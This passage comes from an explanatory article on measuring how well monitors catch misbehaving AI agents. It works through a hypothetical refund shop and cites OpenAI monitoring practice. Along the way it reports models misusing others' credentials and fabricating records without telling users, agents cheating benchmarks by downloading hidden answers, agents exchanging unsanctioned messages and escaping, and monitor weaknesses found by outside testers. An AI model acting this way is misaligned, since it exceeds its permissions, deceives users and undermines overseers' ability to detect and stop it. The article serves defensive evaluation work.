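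OpenAI warned that if later generations decline as much, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't complete its own tests of Astra working as an agent, so those tests provide no outside evidence of how well a monitor would work in that setting.

A company that measured its monitor's recall on an older model should therefore measure it again on a new one, even if the monitor hasn't changed. A less informative chain of thought wouldn't affect a reward model that reads only the refund conversation. The shop could still use g-mean² to decide what evidence to give the reward model. If a version that reads only the messages has 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, it scores 0.54. If adding the record of button clicks improves those rates to 95% and 1%, the score rises to 0.94.

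### Planting known failures

The shop can create bad sessions itself and send them through the check along with the real ones, using test accounts so that no money moves. If it plants 200 and the check catches 150, recall on those sessions is 75%, with a 95% range of about 69% to 81%. This estimate is far more precise than the audit's, and nobody has to read 10,000 sessions to get it.

But the planted faults may not resemble the real ones. Suppose the check catches 90% of planted refunds for the wrong amount and 30% of planted refunds without confirmation. If the shop plants equal numbers of each, overall recall is 60%. If 80% of the real faults are missing confirmations and the rest are wrong amounts, recall in operation is only 42%. The audit can provide a rough estimate of the real proportions. The shop can also ask staff to pick out the planted sessions from a mix of planted and real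 ones. If staff can do this easily, the reward model may be reacting to the same artificial details they noticed.

OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those built on the related models Terra and Luna, but OpenAI had optimised the monitors' instructions for Sol. A fair comparison would require tuning the instructions for each model separately.

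OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change a task or its surroundings, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, and one that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can expose failures that would almost never appear in ordinary traffic, and OpenAI uses those failures to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them. The search can't be used to estimate how common these failures are, because the auditor keeps looking until it finds one.

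Outsiders may test for weaknesses that a company's own staff overlook. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood before its expansion. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR originally announced that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities, but according to Diario TI, METR corrected this a week later because one repair was still in progress. The testers haven't verified the repairs.

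### Comparing the check with another scorer

A second scorer can find some bad sessions that the first misses. Suppose it scores the same million sessions and finds 300 truly bad ones, 240 of which the first scorer also flagged. If the two scorers make independent mistakes, the first has a recall of 240/300, or 80%.

The audit put the same scorer's recall at about 50%. The two results can differ because some faults are easier to detect than others. If there are 798 bad sessions, the second scorer found 240 of the 400 that the first had flagged, but only 60 of the 398 that the first had missed. When the same faults are easy for both scorers to detect, comparing the scorers overestimates the recall of each.

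A scorer that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that cheat in benchmarks. Its system records events in the testing software, such as which files reached the scoring program. Human reviewers labelled 456 runs selected from more than 31,000. BenchShield was 96% accurate in identifying whether an agent had used an available shortcut, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

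In one task, an agent built a method for matching records from the files it was given. Another agent downloaded the hidden answers and copied them. Both got full marks, so a scorer needs evidence of where the answers came from to distinguish the two runs.

The gap between 96% and 36% probably overstates the advantage. Reviewers found reward hacking in 69% of the labelled runs, so a detector that always answered "yes" would have beaten 36% on a yes-or-no question. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that records of events can't settle every case, since an agent can respect every technical boundary and still exploit a badly designed scoring rule. In the shop, a record of a button click proves that the customer clicked, but she may have misunderstood what she was agreeing to.

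### Time to detection

A check that eventually catches every fault may still be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. A target like this must account for how often the check runs. If the check runs every 30 minutes, the next review may start almost 30 minutes after a fault begins, which leaves almost no time for the review.

The measured delay also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's replay measured it from the agents' escape in July, but the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Measured from the first unsanctioned message, the delay would have been much longer unless the new monitors had caught those messages too.

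An alarm doesn't stop the harm by itself. In the September case, a person was looking at the alert within 18 minutes, but Tom's Hardware reports that the automatic "kill switch" failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A refund agent that pays a customer every ten seconds would make about 900 more payments in that time. The shop should test the whole sequence, including whether a pause blocks the next payment.

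The worst delays may not show up in an average, especially if it leaves out faults that were never detected. Suppose the shop plants ten faults and detects seven of them, after 4, 6, 9, 12, 20, 45 and 90 minutes. The median for those seven is 12 minutes. If the three undetected faults are counted as taking longer than the rest, the median for all ten is about 32 minutes. The 12-minute figure would improve if the check stopped detecting difficult faults, so the shop should also report the share of faults it never detected.

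### Cost per true alert

The shop also has to decide whether each fault it finds is worth the expense:

cost per true alert = (computing cost + reviewing cost) / number of true alerts

In the audit example, staff spend about 417 hours reading the 5,000 flagged sessions, which costs $12,500 at $30 an hour. If scoring costs a fifth of a cent per session, scoring all million sessions adds $2,000, for a total of about $36 per true alert across the 400 true alerts. Including the audit of 10,000 sessions would add $25,000 and raise the cost per true alert to about $99.

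The average cost is a poor guide to whether the shop should flag more sessions. Suppose a more lenient threshold flags another 5,000 sessions and finds 80 more bad ones. The average cost, excluding the audit, rises from $36 to about $56, but each additional bad session costs $156 to find. That is too much to spend recovering a $54 refund, though it may be reasonable if some of those cases are large frauds or if the same fault would otherwise continue for months. OpenAI hasn't published the detection rates outsiders would need to do a similar calculation.

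| Method | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|
| Replay | A kind of failure that hasn't happened before |
| Tests built from incidents | Behaviour that appears only when the agent doesn't suspect a test |
| Audit of unflagged sessions | A very rare fault, or one that isn't visible in the record |
| Monitorability tests | Misbehaviour unlike the tasks in the suite |
| Planted failures | A fault that nobody thought to plant |
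| Second scorer | A fault that both scorers overlook |
| Time to detection | A fault that never raises an alarm |
| Cost per true alert | Harm from the cases the check didn't catch |
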